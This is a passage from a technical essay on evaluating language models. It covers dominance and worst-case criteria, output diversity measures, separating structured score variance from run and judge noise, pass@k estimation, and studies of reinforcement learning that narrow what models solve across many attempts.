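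An equivalent test is to compare the average of the worst 1% of outputs, the worst 2%, and so on up to 100%. In the worked example, the worst 10% of outputs average 0.61 for A and 0.44 for B. When Nitsure and colleagues ranked language models by dominance, Flan-T5 came close to last, but it ranked sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard statistic based on how often a model beats the others.

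Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean is a popular shortcut, but it can rank the better system lower. Suppose one system always scores 0.50, and another scores 0.50 nine times in ten and 1.00 the tenth time. The second never scores lower than the first, but its mean is 0.55 and its standard deviation is 0.15, so the shortcut gives it 0.40 and ranks it below the first. This happens because the standard deviation penalises scores above the mean as much as scores below it. Subtracting only the average shortfall below the mean (0.045 here) gives the second system 0.505, which correctly ranks it above the first.

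Full dominance is hard to establish from a limited sample, so Nitsure and colleagues also use a looser version that measures how badly dominance fails. They square the difference between the two systems' scores at each percentile. The violation ratio is the share of the total that comes from percentiles where the supposedly better system scores lower. It is 0 under full dominance and 1 when the order is completely reversed. For A over B it is about 0.09, so A comes close to first-order dominance. B still wins on the best of three, because the violation lies entirely in the top quarter of scores, where the best of three often falls. Near-dominance is therefore a poor guide for anyone with a selector.

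### When outputs should differ

The rules so far depend only on scores, but two outputs can have the same score and differ in content. Ten copies of one good gift idea are worth little more than one copy, while ten different ideas give the user a choice. For a factual question, though, the user wants the same answer all ten times.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks into eight categories by the kind of difference between outputs that a user would find meaningful.

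| Kind of task | Example | Differences that matter |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll of an imaginary die | Another option |
| Problem with a checkable solution | Number of divisors of 196 | Another method, same result |
| Open-ended problem or design | Comfortable room that uses little energy | Another approach |
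| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Another factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Another plot, tone or theme |
| Advice or opinion | Mother's Day gift | Another viewpoint |

They checked the categories with 22 people, who judged whether pairs of responses were meaningfully different. Half used the category definitions and half used their own sense of "different". The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90 over 105 pairs. The test was small, with 15 pairs per category and none from mathematics, but it suggests that the categories match what people already mean by "different". Language-model judges given the same definitions agreed with people better than standard measures of vocabulary or general meaning did.

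The researchers then collected five responses to each of 344 prompts from five models. When they made a general request for diverse responses, the models gave about two different answers on average to questions with a single correct one, so at least one was wrong. When the prompt described the kind of difference that suited the task, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet gave only one answer. On mathematics problems, the general request didn't produce different methods, while the specific one produced two or three. On the open-ended categories, the specific request produced more meaningful variety from all five models.

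GPT-4o lost almost no quality by producing this variety when Jain and colleagues measured both in ways that suited the task. When they instead counted different words and used a general-purpose quality score, the same model's trade-off seemed large. The loss was more noticeable for the two open-weight models, which often misidentified the kind of task. They classified about 50% of prompts correctly, compared with 85% for the commercial models.

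When a single diversity score covers mixed tasks, a system's strengths on some tasks can cancel out its weaknesses on others. A system that always gives the same response should rank first when asked for a capital city and last when asked for a riddle. On open-ended tasks, a sensible criterion is the number of meaningfully different outputs that are good enough to use.

### Leaderboards and their users

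A public leaderboard applies the same payoff rule to everyone. In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) compare this rule with a user's by treating both the leaderboard and the user as consumers of models. The leaderboard's utility depends only on a model's rank. The user's utility rises with any gain in accuracy, and also depends on cost, speed, fairness and how well the model handles unusual inputs.

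Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of a task on which two simple models score 78% and 81% and a large one scores 92%. A light model that scored 85% might suit many users best, but it would not top the leaderboard, so developers have little reason to build it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that no ranking can satisfy everyone. They want leaderboards to publish figures such as model size, energy use and response time, so that users can apply their own weights.

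Cost also matters in the example of A and B. Three outputs from B are worth 0.752 and one from A is worth 0.70, but B needs two more calls. If each call costs more than about 0.026 on the quality scale, one output from A is the better choice.

Users may not know how to put such a price on quality. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest asking them concrete questions, such as how much they would pay to cut a model's response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds. Another option is to look at which models people choose, though Ethayarajh and Jurafsky caution that usage data are rarely public and that people may choose without full information.

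Separate rankings for different groups of users can also help. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) compares rankings for specific combinations of language and task with rankings from random subsets of the data. Near-certain wins of one model over another were much more common in the rankings by language and task. Because the random subsets also use less data, smaller samples alone don't explain the difference. Some of the uncertainty in an overall ranking therefore seems to come from mixing users who want different things.

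### From use to criterion

The table uses the normally distributed A and B. Averaging several outputs, or using them to improve the system over time, requires other criteria.

| How the outputs will be used | Rank systems by | Effect of spread | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output, each point of quality worth the same | Mean score | None | A |
| One output, low scores especially costly | Mean payoff, or average of the worst outputs | Hurts | A |
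| One answer or a refusal, with errors of unequal cost | Mean payoff on the user's own mix of questions | Depends on where the errors fall | Scores alone don't settle it |
| Best of k, with a reliable selector | Expected best of k, less the cost of the calls | Helps | A for k = 2, B for k = 3 or more, if calls are free |
| All k outputs must be acceptable | Chance that all k pass | Hurts if the bar is below the mean | A with a bar at 0.60 |
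| One output must clear a high bar | Share of outputs above the bar | Helps | B with a bar at 0.85 |
| One output must clear a low bar | Share of outputs above the bar | Hurts | A with a bar at 0.60 |
| User wants several options | Number of different, usable outputs | Variety of content helps | Scores alone don't settle it |
| User wants one fixed answer every time | Accuracy and agreement between attempts | Hurts | Scores alone don't settle it |

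## Measure variation and separate it from noise

Many of these criteria depend on how widely a system's scores spread. To tell structured variation from noise, an evaluator has to design a test that separately measures differences between conditions, between repeated answers, and between the judge's verdicts.

### Collecting the scores

The stressors and their strengths should come from the conditions the system will work in. A bank could sample last year's requests and record how many contained contradictory notes or outdated figures and how severe those problems were. The range of strengths matters because, if a system's score falls linearly as a stressor gets stronger, doubling the range quadruples the variance that the stressor causes.

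The evaluator then applies every stressor to the same base inputs, keeps a clean version of each input, and runs every version several times. Repeated runs are needed even at temperature zero, because the output can still vary. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that rounding makes a long sum depend slightly on the order in which a chip adds the numbers, and that this order can change with the other requests a server is handling. In the paper's example, a model completing a recipe gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the text may then differ.

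The number of runs needed depends on what is being measured. With n runs and roughly normal scores, the standard error of a variance is about √(2/(n − 1)) times the variance. Five runs of one input give an error of 71%, which is too large to show whether that input is unusually unpredictable. Five runs of each of 50 inputs, pooled, give an error of 10%, which is good enough to estimate the system's typical run-to-run variance.

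The judge shouldn't know which condition an output came from, so the evaluator removes the labels and shuffles the outputs from all systems and conditions. A judge that reads a stressed prompt can still recognize the condition. One remedy is to write an answer key for each case, including any contradiction the answer should point out, and have the judge score against the key without seeing the prompt.

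The order of the runs should be random too, because providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. If all the clean inputs ran before an update and all the stressed ones after it, any change the update caused would look like an effect of stress.

### Splitting the variance

Wang's split of benchmark scores by question is one case of the law of total variance, which works for a score Y and any condition S, such as the type of stress:

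variance of Y = variance of (average of Y given S) + average of (variance of Y given S)

The part before the plus sign measures how far apart the conditions' averages are. The part after it is the spread that remains within a condition. Applying the law again within each condition separates the runs from the judge:

total variance = variance between stress types + variance between runs + variance between judgements of one output

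Suppose the inputs are equally difficult and the total variance is 0.020, of which 0.006 comes from the type of stress, 0.010 from run-to-run differences and 0.004 from the judge. Stress type then accounts for 30% of the variance. If the evaluator averages five runs and the judge scores each one separately, the random errors partly cancel and the noise variance falls to a fifth, from 0.014 to 0.0028. The variance from stress type is still 0.006, so its share rises to 68%.

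| What the evaluator averages | Stress type | Runs | Judge | Total | Stress share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, judged once | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.0200 | 30% |
| One run, judged five times | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.0008 | 0.0168 | 36% |
| Five runs that share one judging error | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.0120 | 50% |
| Five runs, judged separately | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.0008 | 0.0088 | 68% |

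(A shared judging error might arise if the judge read all five outputs in one go.)

The evaluator can estimate the three parts from the data in this order:

1. Judge some outputs twice. Half the average squared difference between the two scores is the judge's variance.
2. Take the variance between runs of the same input under the same stress, and subtract the judge's variance. In the example, this is 0.014 − 0.004 = 0.010.
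3. Take the variance between the averages for each stress type, and subtract the noise left in those averages. With five runs per type, this is 0.0088 − 0.0028 = 0.006.

The last subtraction is easy to forget, and skipping it makes the estimate of the structured part almost 50% too large. The estimate can be slightly negative, which usually means any effect of stress type is too small to detect with that many runs.

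Real inputs differ in difficulty, so the evaluator should first subtract each base input's average across conditions from its scores. Some of the remaining variation will depend on the combination of input and stress. For example, contradictions may do more harm in long reports than in short ones. This variation is structured only if a feature of the input, such as length, predicts it.

The amount of structured variance is a better basis for comparing systems than its share, because the share rises whenever the evaluator adds runs. Raw spread is even worse than the share because it includes noise from the runs and the judge. A second system with a variance of 0.002 from stress type, 0.020 from runs and 0.004 from the judge has a total variance of 0.026. By raw spread, it would rank above the system in the example, though it has only a third as much structured variance.

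### Checking that the structure is real

A stress share of 68% can come from a small sample or a faulty measure, so the structured part should be tested. The simplest test is to shuffle the stress labels, keeping each output with its base input, and recompute the variance between stress types. After a thousand shuffles, the real value should exceed nearly all the shuffled ones. In the example, the averages of five runs have a variance of about 0.0088 with the real labels and about 0.004 with shuffled ones. If the real value falls in the middle of the shuffled values, the labels explain none of the variation.

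Repeated clean inputs test the measure itself. The evaluator runs each clean input as many times as the stressed ones, divides the runs into arbitrary groups, and analyzes them the same way. The input is the same in every group, so the structured variance should be close to zero. If the analysis finds about as much structure in the clean reruns as in the stressed ones, it is counting noise as structure. It is also a mistake to use the clean reruns as the noise level for stressed inputs, because a system's answers may become more erratic under stress.

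The next step is to split the runs at random into two halves, compute the average score for each stress type in each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. The expected correlation equals the stress share, about 0.30 with one run per half and 0.68 with five. A correlation near zero means the pattern doesn't repeat. If the test includes several systems, the one with the most structured variation may also differ between the two halves, in which case the ranking is mostly noise. A correlation over only four stress types is very uncertain, so it is better to use many combinations of stress and input.

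Predicting scores on held-out inputs is the test closest to how someone would use the structure. The evaluator learns the pattern from some inputs, predicts the scores on others, and compares the error with the error from always guessing the overall average. A base input and all its stressed versions must stay on the same side of the split, or the test will reward memorising the input. In the example, even perfect knowledge of stress type would remove only 30% of the squared error on single scores, so a modest improvement is not a concern. If the predictions are no better than the overall average, the pattern is specific to the sampled inputs, and a router couldn't use it on new ones.

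All four checks can pass even when the judge has a consistent bias. If a judge deducts 0.1 whenever it sees a contradiction, however well the answer handles it, the resulting pattern persists after splitting and predicts new scores. Only a different kind of scorer, such as a person or a test suite, can reveal the bias.

### How much noise there is in practice

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reasoning strategies (ways of prompting a model or searching through its answers) on one model, and 12 models with one prompting setup. It ran each combination 30 times on six tasks. On a question-answering task, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of runs. If the scores are roughly normal, comparing five-run averages would raise that to about 95%.

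They call about three quarters of the variance structured, and attribute only 1.2% (strategies) and 0.6% (models) to repeat effects. These percentages seem to understate the noise, because a repeat effect in their analysis is a run that is better or worse across a whole benchmark. The analysis already accounts for how well each system does on each question, so most of the unexplained quarter should be the same system doing better or worse on the same question between runs. Much of the structured variance also helps little in choosing a system, because it includes questions that are hard for every system.

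Potatmitis and colleagues then tried to reduce the run-to-run variance. Neither lowering the temperature to zero nor increasing reasoning effort made a difference. Clearer prompts and better parsing of the answers raised average scores but left the variance unchanged. On a number puzzle, the variance fell when they replaced the program that scores the intermediate steps of a search with a perfect one. Some of a system's variance may therefore come from an unreliable scorer inside it.

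Strategies with higher average scores tended to have less run-to-run noise. The published figures for the ten strategies give a rank correlation of 0.50 between average score and low run-to-run noise, and the strategy with the best average also had the least noise. The clearest exception had the worst average and the third-lowest noise.

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) separates the judge's noise from variation between generated applications. Models in this benchmark build complete web applications, and an AI agent then clicks through them to see what works. For six applications and three models, the researchers generated each application five times and scored each version once. They also scored one fixed version five times. They attribute 92.5% of the variance in scores to generation for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 92.1% for GPT-5.2 and 73.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

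Those shares treat the two sets of results as separate sources of variance. But the judge also scored each newly generated application, so the variance between generations already includes the judge's variance. Subtracting the judge's variance, as in the steps above, gives corrected shares of about 92%, 91% and 64%. For Sonnet, more than a third of the apparent variation between applications may therefore come from the judge.

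Gemini's fixed versions scored 37.6% on average, while its fresh generations averaged 19.4%. An evaluator who rescored only the fixed versions would have seen consistent scores, but their average would have been nearly twice the model's typical result.

Tran and colleagues also had people and several models score the same steps. The people agreed with each other on 89% to 94% of steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with them on 86%, and GPT-5.2 on 36%.

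### The same changes, measured in different ways

How much a system varies also depends on what the evaluator measures. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, Sagenschneider (2026) had an AI agent add the same 60 business rules, one at a time, to two versions of a web application that differed in architecture, meaning how the code is organised. The version built with the Spring framework handles requests in a single controller, and the version built with OfficeFloor passes them through a chain of separate functions. The agent worked from four sets of instructions, ranging from a bare request to a formula for good structure, with ten runs of each.

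For each metric, Sagenschneider divided the gap between the highest and lowest averages under the four instructions by the overall average. On measures of how much complexity the code contained, the two versions varied about equally, with Spring-to-OfficeFloor ratios of 0.6 to 1.1. On eleven measures of where the complexity was located, Spring varied 2.7 to 10 times as much as OfficeFloor. For example, the gap in the share of changes made to the most-edited file was 110% of the average in Spring and 11% in OfficeFloor.

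Sagenschneider, who is affiliated with OfficeFloor, chose the eleven measures. Across all 200 metrics, the median ratio of Spring's variation to OfficeFloor's was 1.38, so Spring was usually only a little more variable. When Sagenschneider added a condition in which a second AI agent reviewed each change, the largest ratio fell from 10.0 to 2.0, because the reviewer rearranged the OfficeFloor code as well. An evaluator should therefore fix the metrics and the conditions before seeing any results.

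A range also includes noise. With ten runs per condition, the highest and lowest of four averages would differ by about 0.65 of the run-to-run standard deviation even if the instructions had no effect. The more concentrated code did better on comprehension, cost and time, so the steadier design wasn't better overall.

### Measuring variety in the outputs

Everything above concerns scores, but someone who wants ten different gift ideas needs to know how much the outputs themselves differ. The usual measures of that difference often give conflicting results.

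| Measure | What it computes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers | The number of different answers | How often each occurs, and how different they are |
| Entropy | −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of outputs giving each answer | How different the answers are |
| Embedding distance | The average distance between outputs, after a model turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning | How many separate ideas there are |
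| Vendi score | The effective number of different outputs, allowing for similarity | Whatever the similarity measure misses |

Suppose one system suggests flowers eight times, a book once and a scarf once, while another suggests them four, three and three times. Both give three distinct answers, but their entropies are 0.64 and 1.09. Raising e to the entropy gives the effective number of answers, which is 1.9 for the first system and 3.0 for the second. Entropy doesn't measure how similar the answers are, so it counts roses and tulips as just as different as roses and a concert ticket.

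Embedding distance accounts for similarity, but an average can hide how the outputs are grouped. For example, ten outputs might form two groups of five, identical within each group and completely different between groups. The average distance over all pairs is then 25/45, or 0.56. Ten outputs that all lie 0.56 from one another have the same average, though they contain ten different ideas rather than two.

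The Vendi score separates these cases. It starts from a table of similarities between every pair of the n outputs, with 1 for identical outputs, and divides every entry by n. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of that table, the score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi score is 2 for the two groups and 6 for the ten evenly spaced outputs. It would be 10 only if the ten outputs had nothing in common. If the similarity measure treats a change of wording as a change of meaning, the Vendi score will be too high.

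Variety can be structured or random, just as scores can. Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026), in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, split the entropy H of the outputs Y to a prompt X much as the law of total variance splits scores. Their Z is something the user varies on purpose, such as an outline that sets the tone and perspective:

H(Y | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + H(Y | X, Z)

I(Y; Z | X) is the variety that comes from the outlines, and H(Y | X, Z) is the variety that remains when the outline stays the same. Dividing I(Y; Z | X) by the variety of the outlines gives a transmission score, the share of the outlines' variety that reaches the outputs. In tests on five tasks and four models, giving each output its own outline produced more variety than sampling again, at similar quality. With few outlines, the method overestimates the variety that comes from them, so this split needs a check for false structure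 too.

### Counting only usable outputs

None of the four measures accounts for quality, and random text would score well on most of them. Pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, accounts for correctness but not for how varied the correct answers are. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines quality and variety by counting the different outputs that meet a quality threshold and dividing by the number of attempts.

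One study gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and collected 32 programs for each task. A program passed if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two programs counted as different if they returned different results on at least one test input. The study also collected stories for 100 writing prompts and used a language model to judge their quality and similarity.

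The comparison was mainly between base models, which have learned only to continue text, and preference-tuned models, which developers have trained further on judgements of which outputs people prefer. All were versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. By embedding distance, the preference-tuned models' programs were less varied by 2.29 standard deviations, but they were more varied by 1.29 when only working programs counted. The result reversed in the same way for stories, from 4.58 less varied to 1.53 more varied.

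The gain came from having more usable outputs. Among working programs alone, preference-tuned models were more repetitive than models trained only on example answers. Suppose a base model writes 8 working programs in 32 attempts, all different, and a tuned model writes 28, of which 14 are different. The tuned model is more repetitive, but the user has 14 different programs to choose from instead of 8. A user who can easily discard failures and has no limit on attempts might still prefer the base model.

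The result depends on the quality threshold and the formula. A program that runs may still do nothing useful, and a stricter test could change the order again. Shypula and colleagues also give a pairwise formula for programs, which counts a working program and a failed one as different. Sixteen copies of one working program and 16 failures would score 0.52 on that formula, although the user has only one working program to choose from. The simple count gives 1/32, or 0.03, because only one of the 32 outputs is a distinct working program.

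### When stress reorders average quality

Stress can also change which system has the best average, as it did in the Santander study. Suppose model C recognises animals partly by the background and scores 95% on familiar photographs but 60% on photographs from new places. Model D relies on the animal itself and scores 90% and 80%. C has the higher average only if fewer than 20% of the photographs come from new places. Realistic proportions of stressed inputs therefore matter for ranking averages as well as for measuring variation.

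Such reversals looked rare for a while. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar data with their accuracy on shifted data, which came from a different source or had added distortions. On many image tasks, the rescaled accuracies fell almost exactly on a rising line. For one common set of photographs and a new set collected in nearly the same way, the line explained 99.7% of the variance. On such tasks, the ranking on familiar data is a good guide to the ranking on shifted data.

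Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions, including Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models look for breast cancer. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, used the same images to retrain the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks many times, for one to ten passes through the data. For most of the networks, the versions that did better at familiar hospitals tended to do worse at the new one. The team also found inverse patterns to some extent in four of five other datasets.

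Earlier studies could miss this pattern because of the models they compared. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the models with ten passes and put all the networks on one chart, the falling lines disappeared. Developers often choose a model by its accuracy on familiar data, but where the line falls, that method discards the models that would do best under stress.

A positive correlation across a whole test set can also hide a negative one within part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for groups of examples on which models that were more accurate on familiar data did worse. The correlation between models' accuracy on familiar and shifted data was 0.86 across a full set of 71,433 chest X-rays, but −0.60 on a selected 55,000 of them.

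A search for negative correlations will tend to find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues used one group of models to choose the examples and other models to test the correlation. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the negative one. In one image dataset, though, the largest subset with a negative correlation was only 6% of the examples. How often the ranking reverses seems to vary a lot from task to task.

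The evidence on language models is thinner, but it also suggests that a single stress test is not enough. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compares OLMo2's results on several shifted test sets, most of which test whether the model can tell if one sentence follows from another. After the researchers controlled for performance on familiar data, performance on one shifted set had no clear relation to performance on another. The ranking of systems under contradictory prompts may therefore be a poor guide to their ranking under outdated ones.

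The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compares a model's accuracy during training with its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the correct text is under the model. On familiar data, lower perplexity closely tracked higher accuracy (correlation −0.94). On shifted data, the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities, so choosing by perplexity would have ruled it out. The mismatch arose because later versions had become more confident, including when they were wrong.

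## Score systems that get several attempts

A programmer with a good test suite can ask a model for ten programs and keep one that passes. When outputs either pass or fail, the expected best of k is pass@k, the share of problems a system solves at least once in k attempts. Some users instead need to know the chance that all k attempts succeed. For example, a company whose agent processes refunds every day gains little if the agent gets only one refund in ten right.

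If a system solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance that all k attempts succeed = pᵏ

The evaluator works out the figure for each problem and then averages over the problems.

For example, on a test with two problems, Model A might always solve one and never solve the other, while Model B solves each 30% of the time.

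| Criterion | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 50% | 30% |
| At least one success in two | 50% | 51% |
| At least one success in five | 50% | 83% |
| Two successes in two | 50% | 9% |

A leads with one attempt. With two, B leads narrowly if one success is enough, but A leads if both attempts must succeed. Extra attempts don't help A because it always solves one problem and never solves the other.

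An evaluator who knew only the averages would miss this. Putting A's average of 50% into the formula for two attempts gives 75%, which would be right if A solved each problem half the time. The formula for at least one success is concave in p, and the formula for all successes is convex. By Jensen's inequality, if two models have the same average, the one whose success rate varies more from problem to problem tends to have lower pass@k and higher all-attempts reliability.

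### Estimating both figures from a sample

Evaluators have to estimate these figures from a limited number of attempts. They could make exactly k attempts at each problem and see whether any passes, but the result is noisy. *PythonSaga* (2024), which credits pass@k to Kulal and colleagues (2019), mentions this high variance. The usual method comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The evaluator makes n attempts, with n at least as large as k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

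estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. By the same reasoning, C(c, k) / C(n, k) estimates the chance that all k succeed. With three correct answers in ten attempts and k = 2, there are 45 possible pairs, of which 21 are entirely wrong and 3 entirely right. The estimates are therefore 53% for at least one success and 7% for two.

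Putting the observed success rate, c/n, straight into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives too low a figure on average. Suppose p is 0.5, so the true pass@2 is 75%, and the evaluator estimates it from two attempts. The evaluator sees no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two a quarter of the time. The shortcut gives 0%, 75% and 100% in these cases, a weighted average of 62.5%. The estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, a weighted average of 75%. For all-attempts reliability, the shortcut gives too high a figure, averaging 37.5% when the true figure is 25%.

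### When training improves one attempt and harms many

The best-known reversals between one attempt and many involve reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train models on tasks with checkable answers. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. In GRPO, a popular version of this method, the size of the adjustment for each answer depends on how its score compares with the average for its group. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the scores equal the average, so the group provides no training signal.

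*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Training increased both the number of problems a model almost always solved and the number it never solved. In one run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

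Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but doesn't add new ones. Loss of variety explains only part of the decline. When they raised a trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, raised pass@k at every k.

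*The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on programming contests raised its pass@1 from 21.1% to 25.7% but lowered its pass@128 from 54.1% to 51.6%.

### How rare solutions can disappear

Suppose a base model solves a problem on 1% of attempts. A user who makes 256 attempts will get at least one correct answer 92% of the time. But training typically uses groups of about eight answers, and 92% of those groups contain no correct answer. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that this is how the model loses the rare solution. Groups with no correct answer don't reward the wrong answers, but they don't protect the rare solution either. Updates on other problems change the same parameters and concentrate the model's outputs. If that happens before the model has found and reinforced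 the rare solution often enough, the solution can become too unlikely to find. If its probability fell to 0.01% per attempt, 256 attempts would succeed only 2.5% of the time.

Zhou notes that ideal training, with access to every possible answer and its reward, would make any correct solution more likely, however rare. The problem comes from learning from small samples.

To test the argument, Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. Zhou ran the training three times with different random seeds, each time using 1,000 updates and eight answers per problem, then drew 256 answers to every test problem from the base model and from each trained model. A second method, which Zhou calls per-problem base anchoring, first has the base model attempt each problem eight times. If every attempt fails, the method replaces the usual update on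 that problem with a penalty for moving away from the base model.

| Attempts | Base | GRPO | GRPO with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 29.0% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% | 42.9% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 67.9% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 73.0% |

The reversal between the base model and ordinary GRPO is small. At 256 attempts the base model leads by 0.8 points, and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.7. All three GRPO runs ended below the base model, at 68.3%, 67.6% and 68.9%, but with only three runs, the 95% confidence interval for their average is about 66.7% to 69.9%, which includes the base model's score. GRPO leads by almost 15 points at one attempt, and the loss of that lead by 256 attempts is much clearer than the reversal.

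The losses were concentrated where Zhou expected them, on problems that the base model solved on fewer than 10% of attempts but had a reasonable chance of solving in 256. GRPO lowered pass@256 on these problems by 39 points. The overall drop was only 0.8 points, so either such problems were few or gains elsewhere made up for most of the loss. Zhou's counts of lost problems don't show which, because they seem to conflict with each other.

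On MATH500, an easier benchmark, GRPO raised pass@1 from 34.5% to 74.1% and pass@256 from 96.2% to 97.2%, so the ranking did not reverse. The base model could already solve nearly all the problems in 256 attempts, so there were few rare solutions to lose.

### Training past the useful point

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which appeared a month before Zhou's paper, instead attributes the collapse to further training on problems the model can already solve. If a model gets one answer in eight right, its success rate p is probably high enough that at least one of 256 attempts would almost certainly succeed. More training on that problem can raise pass@1 but hardly pass@256, and it continues to concentrate the model's outputs. Pass@256 hardly rises because a small increase in p raises pass@k by about k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times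 that increase. For k = 256, this multiplier is about 20 at p = 0.01 and practically zero at p = 0.125.

In their experiment, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model made 20 passes through a set of training problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, the model answered 64% of the training problems correctly at least seven times in eight, up from 16%.

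The two accounts are compatible, since Zhou also attributes the loss of rare solutions to updates on other problems. One of Zhou's extra runs directly supports the overtraining account. Stopping after 300 updates instead of 1,000 left pass@1 at 25.0% and raised pass@256 from 68.4% to 70.2%. This was only a single run, but stopping early is easy to try.

In this study, GRPO lowered pass@256 on MATH-500 from 96.2% to 93.0%, whereas Zhou had found a small gain. The two studies used different base models and training problems, so a benchmark that shows no reversal for one pair of models can still show one for another.

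### Which reversals hold up

Evaluators usually find a reversal by plotting two pass@k curves and seeing them cross. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that the estimates at neighbouring values of k use the same answers, so separate error bars at each k can't establish a crossing. Yang instead builds a single confidence band for the difference between the curves, covering all values of k at once. A crossing counts only if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k.

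Yang applied this test to nine publicly available trained models with ordinary answer-length limits. Only one passed, narrowly, and none passed after a correction for the number of models tested. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine as evidence. The curves visibly crossed for all four, but three of the crossings failed the test.

The length limit can also create or hide a crossing. Base models often write longer answers than trained ones, and an answer cut off before its conclusion counts as wrong. On the same 1,000 problems, a model called DeepScaleR never fell behind its base with a limit of 8,000 tokens (pieces of words). It fell behind at 16,000, though not convincingly, and clearly at 32,000. The 8,000-token limit cut off 31% of the base model's answers and 12% of DeepScaleR's.

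Yang then tested four models with the 32,000-token limit on 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training set.

| Trained model | Parameters | Lead over base, 1 attempt | Lead over base, 128 attempts | Where it falls behind (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Between 11 and 61 attempts |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Between 12 and 63 attempts |
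| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No loss found |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No clear loss |

The reversal therefore occurs in some models but not all, and it can be small. For DeepScaleR and ProRL, it comes from 33 problems each, about 3% of the set, that the base model solved at least once in 128 attempts and the trained model never solved. The figures imply that each trained model also solved 11 or 12 problems that the base model never did, so the net loss was just over 20 problems.

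On a lost problem, the trained models typically gave the same wrong answer in more than half of their attempts, and in half the cases it was also the base model's most common mistake. Yang gave ProRL the opening of a correct solution to each of nine problems it persistently failed. Even with the first 4,096 tokens of the solution, it reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

These results count against Zhou's simplified claim that training teaches the model to solve problems above a certain base success rate and makes it lose those below it. The base model solved two mathematics competition problems at the same rate, 14 times in 128, but after training, ProRL solved one 105 times and the other never. Base success rate alone can't explain that difference. Missing correct answers in small groups might still contribute, as Yang acknowledges, because luck and how strongly the model favors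 a wrong answer vary from problem to problem.

### Longer training, wrong reasoning and better methods

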